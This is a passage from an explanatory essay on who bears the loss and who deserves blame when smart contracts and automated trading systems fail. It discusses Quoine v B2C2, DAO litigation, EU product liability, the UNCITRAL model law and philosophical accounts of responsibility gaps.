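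No criminal court has ruled on the taking of The DAO's ether. On the reasoning in the Mango case, a wire fraud charge would be difficult, because the attacker asked for payment and the contract relied on its own out-of-date record. Computer fraud would be a more natural charge. Prosecutors said Spalletta repeatedly withdrew more than he was entitled to until almost nothing was left. The DAO's attacker had done much the same five years earlier. Unlike that attacker, however, Spalletta had no document that defined the code as the whole agreement, so a court would have to decide whether The DAO's terms had authorised the withdrawals.

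## Who bears the loss in law?

Criminal courts decide whether to punish the person who took the money, but someone has to bear the loss even when nobody committed a crime or the culprit cannot be found. The person who lost the money can try to recover it in civil court from the other party to the transaction, the company that operates the system, the members who vote on how a service runs, or the author of the code.

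The best-known ruling on the other party's position is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). It concerned an exchange that a company ran on its own computers, not a smart contract. But the trading programs were deterministic, as smart contracts are, and no one reviewed the trades before they took effect.

### Ether at 250 times its price

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was its main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other customers had someone to trade with. Its Quoter Program placed orders based on prices on other exchanges.

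On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed the passwords for several of its systems but forgot to make the matching changes to the Quoter Program. The program lost access to outside prices and stopped placing new orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Nobody received a warning, because the notification for such errors was switched off.

Over the next six days, trading used up most of the existing orders. This was dangerous for two customers, the trading firm Pulsar and Yu Tomita, who had borrowed ether from Quoine. The exchange kept calculating what it would cost each borrower to buy back the ether they owed, using only the offers on its own market. Suppose a customer owes 100 ether, and sellers ask either 0.04 bitcoin per ether, the normal price, or 10 bitcoin.

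| Ether on offer at 0.04 bitcoin | Ether the customer must buy at 10 bitcoin | Cost of buying back 100 ether |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 4 bitcoin |
| 10 | 90 | 900.4 bitcoin |

The customer owes the same amount in both rows, and the price of ether may be unchanged everywhere else. On 19 April the exchange's program flagged Pulsar and Tomita as possibly unable to repay and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, without checking whether they had enough bitcoin to pay. It spent about 3,000 bitcoin on behalf of Pulsar, which had about 13.5.

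The seller was B2C2, a British trading firm whose software based its prices on the 20 best orders on the exchange. Maxime Boonen, the director who wrote most of the software, had foreseen that it would fail if there were too few orders, so he gave it a fallback selling price of 10 bitcoin per ether. In 13 trades around midnight, B2C2 sold about 309 ether at or just below that price. It received 3,092.5 bitcoin for ether worth about 12.4 bitcoin at the normal rate.

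At 6:15 the next morning, B2C2 emailed Quoine to report a "Major Quoine database breakdown" and ask for an urgent call. Quoine cancelled the trades that day and took the bitcoin back from B2C2's account. B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won, and the appeal judges upheld that result by four to one.

### Why Quoine had no right to cancel

Quoine could reverse the trades in practice because it kept the accounts. But its terms of use stated that once an order was filled, "such an action is irreversible". Quoine argued that this applied only to customers, but the court found no exception for Quoine in the wording.

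Quoine also relied on a risk statement it had posted on its website four weeks before the trades. The statement warned that the system might produce an "aberrant value" and that Quoine could then cancel the transaction. All five judges held that the statement was not part of the contract, because Quoine had not told customers that the page changed their terms. The majority added that the clause would not have helped Quoine anyway. They read it as applying when the system got a customer's order wrong, but these programs had placed exactly the orders they were built to place. Quoine's reading would have let it cancel any trade between two customers whenever it thought the price unreasonable.

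Better terms could have avoided the dispute. After the flash crash of 2010, American exchanges cancelled the trades made at the most extreme prices under their existing rules for obvious errors. If Quoine had adopted a similar rule and told its customers about it, it would probably have been entitled to cancel the disputed trades.

### What the programmer knew

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake, which can release a party from a contract it entered by mistake if the other party knew about the mistake. Singapore law has two versions of this defence. Under the common law, the other party must actually have known, and the mistake must concern a fundamental term such as the price. The contract then counts as never having existed. Equity, a more flexible body of rules that English judges developed alongside the common law, can also apply if the other party should have known about the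 mistake but didn't. The court may then set the contract aside, but only if that party also behaved unfairly.

The court explained the common-law version with *Smith v Hughes* (1871), in which a racehorse trainer bought new oats and refused them because he wanted old ones. If the farmer knew only that the trainer wrongly thought the oats were old, the trainer had to pay. The sale would fail if the farmer knew that the trainer thought he had been promised old oats. Similarly, Pulsar and Tomita had orders to buy at the best available price and did so. Their mistake was assuming that the exchange would work properly. Even the dissenting judge agreed that this mistake did not fit the common-law defence.

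The majority still considered what B2C2 had known, in case another kind of mistake was enough. Nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they took place. Quoine asked the court to imagine that the two sides had met on a trading floor that night, but the majority called this "wholly artificial" because both sides had chosen to trade through programs. The majority looked instead at the programmer's knowledge, because a deterministic program does only what its programmer has set it to do.

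The relevant period for assessing knowledge runs from programming until the trade. If B2C2 had discovered Quoine's fault on 18 April and left its software running to profit from it, that knowledge would have counted.

Under the majority's test, a court asks if the programmer knew, or should have known, that only a mistaken trader would ever take the offer, and if the programmer set the price in order to profit from such mistakes. The judges found neither in Boonen's case. He had lowered the fallback price twice, from a very high number to 50 and then to 10. He had wanted to keep the software running and to protect B2C2 if a trade happened in strange conditions, and he had not thought about customers with loans. The trial judge had called his choice opportunistic but not sinister.

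The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik had criticised the trial judge's version of this rule. They thought it unrealistic to attribute knowledge of a future mistake to a past programmer "a la Nostradamus". The majority answered that the programmer needs to foresee only the type of mistake, not its details.

That answer works for someone who plans to exploit a mistake. Whoever took The DAO's ether would probably fail the test, because they prepared requests that made sense only if the fund's code contained an error. The rule is harder to apply to Boonen, who foresaw an empty market but did not consider in detail why anyone would buy in it. A firm may be safer if its programmer thinks less about how an extreme price could be accepted. The "should have known" standard reduces that advantage, but it applies only under the equitable version, which also requires unfair conduct.

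### Lord Mance's dissent

Jonathan Mance, a former judge of the UK Supreme Court, would have let Quoine set the trades aside. He argued that the majority had left out the state of the market when the contract was made, which courts normally consider. If a seller quotes a price per pound but means per piece, a buyer who knows the market will notice. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges, and nothing on them could explain a price of 10 bitcoin.

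Mance, who described computers as "outworkers, not overlords", instead asked what a reasonable trader would have thought if they had known what was happening. He thought the trader should not keep the gain if the only possible explanation was a serious error. B2C2's email showed that it had concluded there was such an error as soon as it looked.

He based this on equity rather than the common law, so that a court could refuse to undo a trade if someone else had since bought the bitcoin in good faith. He did not think Quoine's carelessness should decide the case, because the same breakdown could have happened without it, for example if a mouse had eaten through the cable to the Quoter Program.

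The majority reasonably objected to this approach. Both sides had agreed to trade without a last look at the price, and traders rely on completed trades immediately. B2C2's software had resold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. If courts could always review a price afterwards, firms would not know which trades they could safely rely on.

Mance still has the better argument on these facts. The price was 250 times the normal one, B2C2 recognised the error within hours, and nobody argued that its resales prevented the trades from being undone. His test would be much harder to apply to a price three times the normal one during real market turmoil. It may also not work in England, where, as the majority noted, the courts seem to doubt that unilateral mistake exists in equity.

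The decision left Quoine owing B2C2 damages, with the amount still to be settled. Quoine could try to recover the money from its two customers, but Pulsar had owned only a tiny part of the bitcoin that Quoine spent for it. Mance also questioned whether Quoine had been authorised to sell bitcoin that Pulsar did not have. Quoine, the operator that caused the breakdown, therefore probably bore most of the loss, although B2C2 had sued it for cancelling the trades, not for the breakdown. Knight Capital had also borne the loss from its own error, because it owned the unwanted shares, and its regulator then penalised it for inadequate controls.

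### Programs that learn

The majority stated its rule for deterministic programs, and critics doubt it can work for systems that learn. The trial judge had expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be "said to have a mind of its own".

Suppose a firm trains a trading system by rewarding it for profit. During training, the system learns to ask a very high price in an almost empty market, because this occasionally pays extremely well. It later sells ether for 10 bitcoin, as B2C2's software did. No programmer chose that price, so asking what the programmers knew when they wrote the training code would not help much. The firm might keep the proceeds of a mistake that its system had learned to exploit, because no person had intended to exploit it. What staff learned later would count only if they had noticed the pattern.

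The word "deterministic" does not clearly distinguish programs written by hand from trained ones. The court took it to imply that the software cannot develop its own responses, which is true of code that a person has written line by line. But a trained system is also deterministic if its developers stop the training and remove any random choices, even though nobody chose its output. It made sense to ask what Boonen was thinking because he had picked the number 10 himself, and the rule suits most smart contracts because a person chose their rules too.

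Mance's test can apply to a learning system without any change, because it does not depend on how the program arrived at the price.

### The United Nations model law

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) writes model laws that countries can choose to enact. In July 2024 it adopted one on automated contracting, which it published with an official guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). It covers deterministic and non-deterministic systems. Under the model law, a contract is not invalid just because no person reviewed it or because its terms are written in code.

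Article 7 determines who is treated as having taken an automated system's action. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding this, for instance in a trading platform's rules. Otherwise, the action is attributed to the person "who uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected. The guide suggests considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action.

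This prevents a firm from blaming its computer as if it were a separate person. It does not by itself make the firm liable, because Article 7 leaves the legal consequences to other rules. It can also be hard to decide who used a system for a particular purpose. In the camera sale, for example, both parties used the escrow, Ines to pay and Tomas to get paid.

Article 8 deals with unexpected actions. It is optional, because some of those who prepared the text thought that existing rules, such as those on mistake, were enough. If one party's system does something unexpected, the other party may not rely on it when both of these conditions are met:

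1. The first party could not reasonably have expected the action.
2. The other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the first party did not expect it.

UNCITRAL mainly had AI systems in mind, but the article also covers programming errors and interference by outsiders. It does not cover a person's typing mistakes, and the parties can agree to a different rule.

Pulsar would have a good case on the first condition, because the trial judge accepted that it had never imagined trades at such prices. The second condition is less certain, because the article does not state when the other party must have had the knowledge. B2C2 could say that nobody there knew anything at the time of the trade, but if knowledge the next morning counts, its own email would be strong evidence against it. B2C2 could also argue that the traders had agreed to a different rule by accepting terms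 that described filled orders as irreversible.

| Test | Whose knowledge matters | When | Result for the 13 trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority in Singapore | The programmer's, or that of whoever runs the program | From programming until the trade | They stand |
| Lord Mance | That of a reasonable trader who knows what happened | Before, during or after the trade | Quoine can set them aside |
| Article 8 of the model law | The other party's, including what it should have known | Not stated | Uncertain |

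The group that prepared the model law discussed a rule for inferring a party's state of mind from how its system was designed and deployed. The rule would have been close to the Singapore majority's approach, but the group left the matter to judges.

Companies can put rules similar to the model law's in their contracts without waiting for their governments to adopt it. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for this, though the European Law Institute had not yet approved them as of May.

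### When the members are the defendants

B2C2 knew whom to sue because Quoine was an identifiable company. A service built from smart contracts may have no such company, only a group of token holders who vote on its settings.

The American company bZeroX ran a service of this kind, which let people make leveraged bets on cryptocurrency prices. In 2021 it handed control to a DAO, later named Ooki DAO. The CFTC said only registered firms could offer such bets and that the service should have checked its customers' identities. In September 2022 the company and its two founders settled for $250,000, and the CFTC sued Ooki DAO. The CFTC treated the DAO as an unincorporated association, a group who act together without forming a company, and counted everyone who had voted with their tokens as a member.

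The CFTC delivered the court papers through a help chat on Ooki DAO's website and an online forum. Judge William Orrick held that a DAO could be sued in this way, and later told the CFTC to serve the founders as well, because they had held tokens. Nobody came to court to defend the DAO. In June 2023 Orrick ordered it to pay $643,542 and to shut down its website.

*CFTC v. Ooki DAO* makes it harder to claim that a DAO is beyond the reach of the courts, but it is weak evidence about what members owe. The judgment was against the DAO, not each voter, and no defendant appeared to contest the CFTC's definition of a member. Summer Mersinger, a CFTC commissioner, had opposed the lawsuit partly because that definition would discourage people from voting. Her concern was reasonable, since the definition would cover a person who votes to make a service safer but exclude a large investor who never votes.

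The case also concerned violations of trading rules rather than compensation for users. Users did seek compensation in *Sarcuni v. bZx DAO*, a lawsuit over the same service. In 2021 a thief tricked one of the service's developers with a fake email and took about $55 million. Users who had lost about $1.7 million sued token holders as partners in a business. In March 2023 a federal judge in California held that they had alleged enough for the case to continue.

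Partners can each be liable for all of a partnership's debts. A person with 1% of the tokens could therefore owe the full $1.7 million if the other partners could not pay, and would then have to seek contributions from them. This is one reason some American states, including Wyoming, let a DAO register as a company with limited liability, so that members normally risk only what they put in.

Suing The DAO's members would not have helped much, because almost everyone who lost money was a member. Damages would mostly have moved the loss from some victims to others.

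### Suing the people who wrote the code

The author of a smart contract is often easier to find than thousands of token holders. Uniswap is an exchange built from smart contracts on which anyone can offer a token for sale. In *Risley v. Uniswap*, Nessa Risley and other buyers had lost money on fraudulent tokens and could not identify the sellers, so they sued the company that developed Uniswap, its founder and several investment firms to recover their losses.

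Judge Katherine Polk Failla dismissed the case in August 2023. She wrote that it "defies logic" to hold the author of a platform's code liable under the securities law in question for a stranger's misuse of it. She compared this to suing the developer of a self-driving car because someone used the car to rob a bank. In February 2025 an appeals court upheld her dismissal of the federal claims but sent the state-law claims back to her.

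The comparison is sound, but it limits what the ruling can show about losses caused by bad code. Uniswap's contracts had exchanged the tokens correctly, and other people had lied about what the tokens were worth. If a self-driving car crashed because of its software, nobody would expect the comparison with bank robbers to protect its developer from liability. The DAO's members could have argued that their case was like the crash, but they would still have had to show that Slock.it owed them a duty of care. Courts are often reluctant to find such a duty when a stranger's carelessness causes only financial loss.

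*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* concerned smart contracts that nobody can change. Tornado Cash is a set of smart contracts that mixes many users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned it because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen money. The law let the Treasury block property in which a foreign person had an interest, and six users argued that some of the contracts were not property.

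In November 2024 a federal appeals court agreed. Owning something normally includes the right to keep others from using it, but the developers had permanently given up their power to change or delete these contracts, so nobody could stop anyone from using them, even after the sanctions. Stone (2026) reports in *Is Tornado Cash Legal in the US Now?* that the Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list on 21 March 2025.

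The court was interpreting a sanctions law and did not decide who must pay when a contract malfunctions. But its description of these contracts shows why victims may have trouble recovering their money. A court order to return the money would be useless, because such a contract has no owner or operator who could carry it out. The victim would have to sue someone for an earlier act, such as releasing the code or giving up the power to repair it.

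In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's founders, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and conspiring to violate sanctions. Stone gives 26 April 2027 as the date of Storm's retrial on those two charges. The case concerns what criminals did with software that worked as designed, so neither verdict would settle who pays for a coding error.

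### Software as a product in the European Union

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product even if the injured person cannot prove that anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) explicitly extends it to software. The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected the start date from 10 December to 9 December.

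Software counts as a product whether it is stored on a device or supplied over the internet, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. According to the directive's introduction, which Lexaris reproduces, "mere source code" is not a product. The directive treats source code, the text that programmers write, as information, like the contents of an e-book. The published source code of a smart contract might therefore fall outside the rules while the running program falls inside them.

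The new European Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Even if the code is public, the rules apply when the supplier charges for the software or takes personal data in exchange, as the International Bar Association's *Liability for software under the new European Product Liability Directive* explains. A volunteer who publishes a smart contract as a hobby would probably be exempt, but a company that publishes its code for free to attract customers for another product might not be.

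The directive would probably do little for people who lose money through a smart contract. It covers death and injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that is not used for professional purposes. Ether that moves to a stranger's account is neither damaged nor destroyed. Users of the Parity wallet would have had a slightly better argument, because the deletion of shared code left their ether permanently out of reach. Only individuals can claim, which excludes trading firms like B2C2.

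Product liability could matter more when a smart contract controls a physical object. Suppose a contract turns on a house's heating when an oracle reports freezing weather. The oracle's operator switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, so freezing point is reported as 32 instead of 0. The heating stays off, the pipes burst and the water ruins the owner's furniture. That is property damage, and the manufacturer could not use its terms of use to escape liability or reduce the damages just because the oracle's operator shared the blame.

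Much would then depend on whether the manufacturer could still update the contract. Normally it can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it released the product. It loses this defence if the defect comes from a lack of safety updates that it could have supplied. A manufacturer that kept the power to upgrade the heating contract would therefore probably have to pay, while one that had given up that power could argue that the contract was safe when released.

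The owner could reply that the contract was defective from the start because it had no check for an implausible temperature. The directive partly supports this argument, since courts must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with the software. If the argument fails, the manufacturer benefits from having given up control, and the owner has a heating system that nobody can repair.

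## Is anyone to blame when nobody foresaw the result?

Blame and payment don't always go together. Under European law, a manufacturer that cannot change its code may avoid paying for a loss, but its engineers may still deserve blame. An insurer pays for a fire it did not start, and a careless programmer owes nothing if the mistake does no harm.

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The person must have had enough control over what they did, and known what they were doing and what might follow. In the encyclopedia's example, John presses a button on a wall and starts a treadmill under Mary, who falls and breaks an arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he did not know what he was doing and seems to have an excuse.

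When a smart contract can't be changed after release, its programmer tends to have control and knowledge at different times. Before release, she controls every line and can test it again or abandon the project, but she may not know about a flaw. She may learn about it later, when she can no longer correct it. If the escrow's programmer notices on day 2 that she typed 14 hours instead of 14 days, she knows exactly what will go wrong but can only warn Ines and Tomas.

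An author who chose to give up control of a smart contract can still be to blame for what it does, even if she can no longer stop it. Someone who releases the handbrake of a car on a hill cannot stop it halfway down, but people still blame them for releasing it. The author's blame depends on what she knew, or should have known, before she released the contract.

### Does the responsibility gap reach code that a person wrote?

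Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do. Normally the operator is responsible if a machine works as specified, and the manufacturer if it does not. Matthias thought that machines that learn do not fit this scheme. One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making her miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings after leaving the factory.

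Matthias argued, however, that a programmer who writes ordinary code line by line can explain every step and "can rightly be held responsible for any misbehaviour of the machine". By his account, then, the responsibility gap does not extend to The DAO's contract or Knight Capital's router.

Some of his reasons still apply to smart contracts. He pointed out that a program may act where its creator cannot see it, or too fast for anyone to supervise. He also assumed that people can always find and fix errors in hand-written code, which is untrue of a contract that nobody can change. A smart contract can therefore be as far beyond its author's control as the lift, even though it does not learn.

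But whoever writes a smart contract controls it until release and can keep some control afterward. Matthias thought society could not do without learning machines, because simpler programs cannot handle tasks such as medical diagnosis or exploring other planets. It is much harder to argue that anyone needed a $150 million fund that nobody could stop. Slock.it could have coded a limit on deposits or a delay on payments, so its lack of control was partly its own choice.

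### Unforeseen and unforeseeable results

A result that nobody predicted is unforeseen, but it is unforeseeable only if a careful person in the same position could not have predicted it. Philosophers usually state the knowledge condition for blame in terms of what a person could reasonably have foreseen, so "nobody expected this" is a weak excuse on its own.

A fair test of whether a result was foreseeable is whether careful work would have revealed it with the time and tools available. Anyone with a deterministic program's code and starting state could in principle work out every result, but if that made every result foreseeable, authors would be to blame even for flaws that several experts had looked for and missed.

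Philosophers also disagree about how much detail a person must foresee. Some think John is to blame for Mary's broken arm only if he expected that kind of injury, while others think it is enough that he expected someone to get hurt. In the Quoine case, Singapore's judges took a middle position and asked whether the programmer had foreseen the type of mistake. The choice of standard matters a great deal for The DAO's programmers, who did not foresee repeated payments but could hardly have ruled out a bug of some kind.

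Mark and colleagues warned The DAO's curators that a bug could cause irrecoverable losses, and Vessenes warned programmers about recursive calls, but both warnings came after the code was live. Slock.it still controlled what it told members, so its public assurance of 12 June is easier to criticise than the original coding mistake.

Nobody at Knight Capital seems to have foreseen that the disused Power Peg code would start running again, but a test after the 2005 change or a second check of the servers would probably have exposed the danger. Some staff had also received the emails about the code, though nobody had told them to treat such messages as warnings.

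It is less clear whether anyone warned MakerDAO's voters about near-zero bids. The auctions existed to deal with falling prices, so the voters could reasonably have asked what would happen if only one bidder took part during a crash. They would have found it harder to foresee that congestion, a shortage of Dai and faulty bots would all reduce the bidding on the same day.

### When not knowing is itself a fault

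In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy describes the common view that ignorance usually excuses a person unless they are to blame for being ignorant. Suppose John's employer had given him a booklet about the buttons and he had thrown it away unread. Throwing it away would be what the philosopher Holly Smith calls a "benighting act", an act or omission that leaves a person ignorant later. Knight's failure to retest Power Peg looks like another example.

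This explanation has a problem if John didn't know that the booklet mattered. In that case he is to blame for throwing it away only if he is also to blame for not knowing, and the same question then arises about whatever led to his ignorance. Some philosophers, called volitionists, think blame must trace back to a wrong that someone did while fully aware that it was wrong, so they accept that much everyday blame is mistaken. The engineer who moved Knight's counter in 2005 probably never thought, "I ought to retest Power Peg, and I won't." If nobody else at Knight had such a thought either, volitionists would say that nobody there deserved blame.

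Wieland (2020), in *Ethics of ignorance*, contrasts this with attributionism, the view that people are to blame whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. A firm that skips tests because other people will bear the losses would be to blame under this view. The view fits Knight less well, since the firm had a strong selfish reason to avoid losing $460 million.

A third group thinks a person can be to blame simply because they should and could have known better. Their standard example is Alessandra, who leaves her dog in a hot car while she collects her children from school. An unexpected dispute keeps her there for hours, she forgets the dog, and she returns to find it unconscious. She cares about the dog and never decided to take a risk, but most people would still blame her. The technician who missed one of Knight's eight servers may be in a similar position. Critics reply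 that people do not choose what they remember, so it is unfair to blame them for forgetting.

The most useful answer for smart contracts relies on awareness of risk. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers hold that a person can be to blame for an act if they are aware of a real chance that it is wrong, even if they do not know that it is. Anyone who writes software knows that programs contain errors. An author who locks strangers' money into code that nobody can change therefore knowingly takes a risk, even with no idea where the error might be. The volitionists' chain can stop at the decision to release the code.

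An author who knows about the risk is not always to blame for a loss. An author who paid for audits, limited deposits and told users about the remaining danger may have done everything a careful person would do. If money then disappears through a flaw that nobody could reasonably have found, it is fair to call the loss bad luck.

### Many hands

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned in 1996 that computers were making it harder to find anyone who would answer for harm. In her account, people are to blame for a harm if they caused it and were at fault in doing so. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, returns to the four obstacles to accountability she described.

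| Obstacle | How it hides responsibility | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | So many people contributed that the cause is hard to trace | At Aave, one firm's program ran into a limit in another group's contract |
| "Bugs" | Programmers treat errors as natural hazards | Chaos Labs called the same incident a "narrow edge case" |
| The computer as scapegoat | People blame the machine and stop looking for a person | Some critics blamed an AI model for Moonwell's wrong price |
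| Ownership without liability | Companies keep the rights to software and disclaim the harm | Terms of use that users must accept before they can start |

People who excuse bugs as unavoidable overlook that the danger of errors is also a reason to take care. Which errors count as unavoidable also changes over time. Cooper and colleagues point out that better tools can turn an inevitable error into a negligent one. AI agents can now search a contract for flaws very cheaply, so an author who releases a contract with a flaw that such a search would have found is harder to excuse than in 2016.

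Many people can contribute to a harm even if each made only a small mistake, or none. Reinhart (2022), in *The many-hands and many-causes problems*, distinguishes this from harm caused by an unexpected combination of factors. Knight had both problems, because the missed server and the moved counter caused damage only in combination, and they were probably the work of different employees.

Voting can also leave gaps in responsibility. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) defines people as responsible for an outcome only if they could have prevented it. Suppose five token holders vote four to one for a dangerous setting. None of the four could have stopped it by changing their own vote, so under this definition none of them is responsible, even if all four understood the danger. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) reports a proof by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that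 suggests such gaps are hard to avoid. For one family of group decisions, a procedure that rules out both gaps and fragmented responsibility has to let a single person decide, which is what DAOs exist to avoid.

The definition seems too narrow, though. If two assassins shoot the same person at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed, neither assassin could have saved the victim by not shooting, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither is responsible. Likewise, the four voters cannot excuse themselves by blaming one another.

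### Writers who deny the gap, and one who welcomes it

*The Accountability Horizon* (April 2026) describes a debate between "fatalists", who think nobody can close the gap, and "deflationists", who think existing institutions can cope with it. It also lists several proposals in between. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) notes that philosophers have not agreed on any of them.

In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He thinks responsibility is flexible enough to cover new machines, partly because it includes the forward-looking task of correcting what went wrong. After the loss at The DAO, people who had not written the code took on something like this task when they worked to recover the ether. But their efforts did not settle whether Slock.it was to blame for the loss.

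Kiener (2025), in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that AI creates too many responsible people. His argument starts from a lorry driver who, through sheer bad luck and no fault of his own, runs over a child. The driver does not deserve blame, but it would be callous of him to say that the death had nothing to do with him. The parents may ask him to explain what happened, and he owes them an answer. Maximilian Kiener thinks people owe such an answer whenever two things are true:

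1. They caused a harm or contributed to it.
2. They had a duty to guard against that kind of harm.

Many engineers, testers, managers and users meet both conditions when an AI system does damage. It is impractical to question them all and unfair to single out a few, which Kiener regards as the real problem.

Neither condition involves learning, so his argument also applies to fixed code. It fits MakerDAO, whose voters may not deserve much blame but did owe borrowers an explanation for cutting the bidding time to 10 minutes. Kiener suggests that once people reliably give such explanations, there may be no need to look for blame unless the explanations reveal a fault. That seems too optimistic when money is missing. A borrower who lost 50 ether would probably welcome an explanation but would also want to know who will pay.

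*Uncovering the gap*, a 2025 article, argues that AI's supposed responsibility gap is an older problem, either the problem of many hands or that of group responsibility. Cases of fixed code give this view some support, because they raise most of the same difficulties without any learning. But they can't show that learning adds nothing, because a person who wrote a fixed rule can at least be asked why they wrote it.

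John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that a gap in responsibility may sometimes be welcome. He has in mind tragic choices, where every option wrongs somebody and whoever has to choose carries a heavy burden. Leaving the choice to a machine can spare people that burden, but only if they do not then insist on blaming someone for the outcome. Liquidation in a crash is a little like this, since either borrowers or lenders will lose and no employee has to decide which.

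But Danaher is writing about autonomous machines, and fixed code offers less relief from having to choose. MakerDAO's voters had chosen the rule in advance, so they still made the choice, only earlier and in calmer conditions. Selling ether for almost nothing was also not a tragic choice, because a better auction could have left both sides better off.

### Blame that falls on the nearest person

When an automated system fails, people may blame the operator closest to the failure. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares this operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. The operator takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

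One of Madeleine Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers reported an accident caused by human error. But a valve had jammed open, and the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water in a vital tank. Managers had also known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident. The operators did make the accident worse, but Elish argues that they received more blame than their limited control justified.

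Knight's technician could easily have become such a figure. The SEC avoided this by focusing on the firm's missing checks and limits, which no technician could have fixed. A smart contract has no operator in a control room, so the nearest people are often its users. When they lose money, others commonly tell them they should have read the code.

### Did the users accept the results?

On one view, users who accept the code accept whatever it does. Matthias offers some support for this, since he thinks people who operate a machine as its manual describes accept responsibility for what it does. For example, someone who uses a candle properly and burns down their own house is responsible, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes, because no buyer expects that.

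The DAO's terms were meant to remove this distinction. They made the code the full description of the product, so nothing the program did could count as a malfunction. But a manual shifts responsibility to users because it lets them predict what the machine will do, and the terms could not do that for the DAO's members.

The consent argument is stronger for professional users. A trading firm that can read the code, knows that flaws are common and deposits money for a high return has accepted a risk, so it has a weaker complaint against a careful author. But accepting a risk does not mean agreeing to the result. A person who walks home through a dangerous district knows they might be robbed, but does not give the robber permission to take their wallet. The firm's consent may therefore partly excuse the author, but it does much less to excuse the person who took the money.

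It also doesn't apply to people who never agreed to anything. Some investors got worse prices because of Knight's trading, and the fall in the price of ether affected holders who had never bought a DAO token.

### More care, or payment without fault

Whoever releases a program that nobody can stop has a stronger duty to check it first. Suppose a contract holds $10 million and has a 2% chance of a serious error. The error would empty the contract if nobody could stop it, but staff who could intervene would limit the loss to $1 million. An audit that halved the chance of an error would reduce the expected loss by $100,000 in the first case and $10,000 in the second.

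| | Nobody can stop the loss | Staff can stop the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the error occurs | $10 million | $1 million |
| Average expected loss (2% of that) | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Average loss the audit prevents | $100,000 | $10,000 |

A $50,000 audit is worth the money in the first version but not in the second. The calculation leaves out the risk that staff will misuse their power to stop the contract. Giving up that power to protect users can be a responsible choice, but the author is choosing one risk over another on their behalf and should be able to explain why.

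Requiring the person who deploys such a program to pay regardless of fault is a bigger step. Cooper and colleagues favour this rule, strict liability, for harms that many people helped produce. Without it, they argue, victims must bear losses that everyone else calls bad luck. The rule makes people who were well placed to prevent the harm pay for it, which gives them a reason to take more care. Nobody has to prove what anyone knew, so the volitionists' chain of excuses does not arise.

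With smart contracts, the person who deploys the code may not be the one best placed to prevent the harm. Whoever deployed the copy of the code that became The DAO had not written it. A rule that the deployer pays would have made that person liable for more than $50 million because of Slock.it's mistake, and they almost certainly could not have paid. The law would then have put the blame on someone with little control over the failure, as in Elish's crumple zone.

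Strict liability makes more sense for a company that designs a service, earns fees from it and can buy insurance. Such a company should not escape liability just because it gave up the power to repair its code. It could have limited deposits before releasing the code, and users who rely on code that nobody can repair need someone to compensate them for losses more than other users do.
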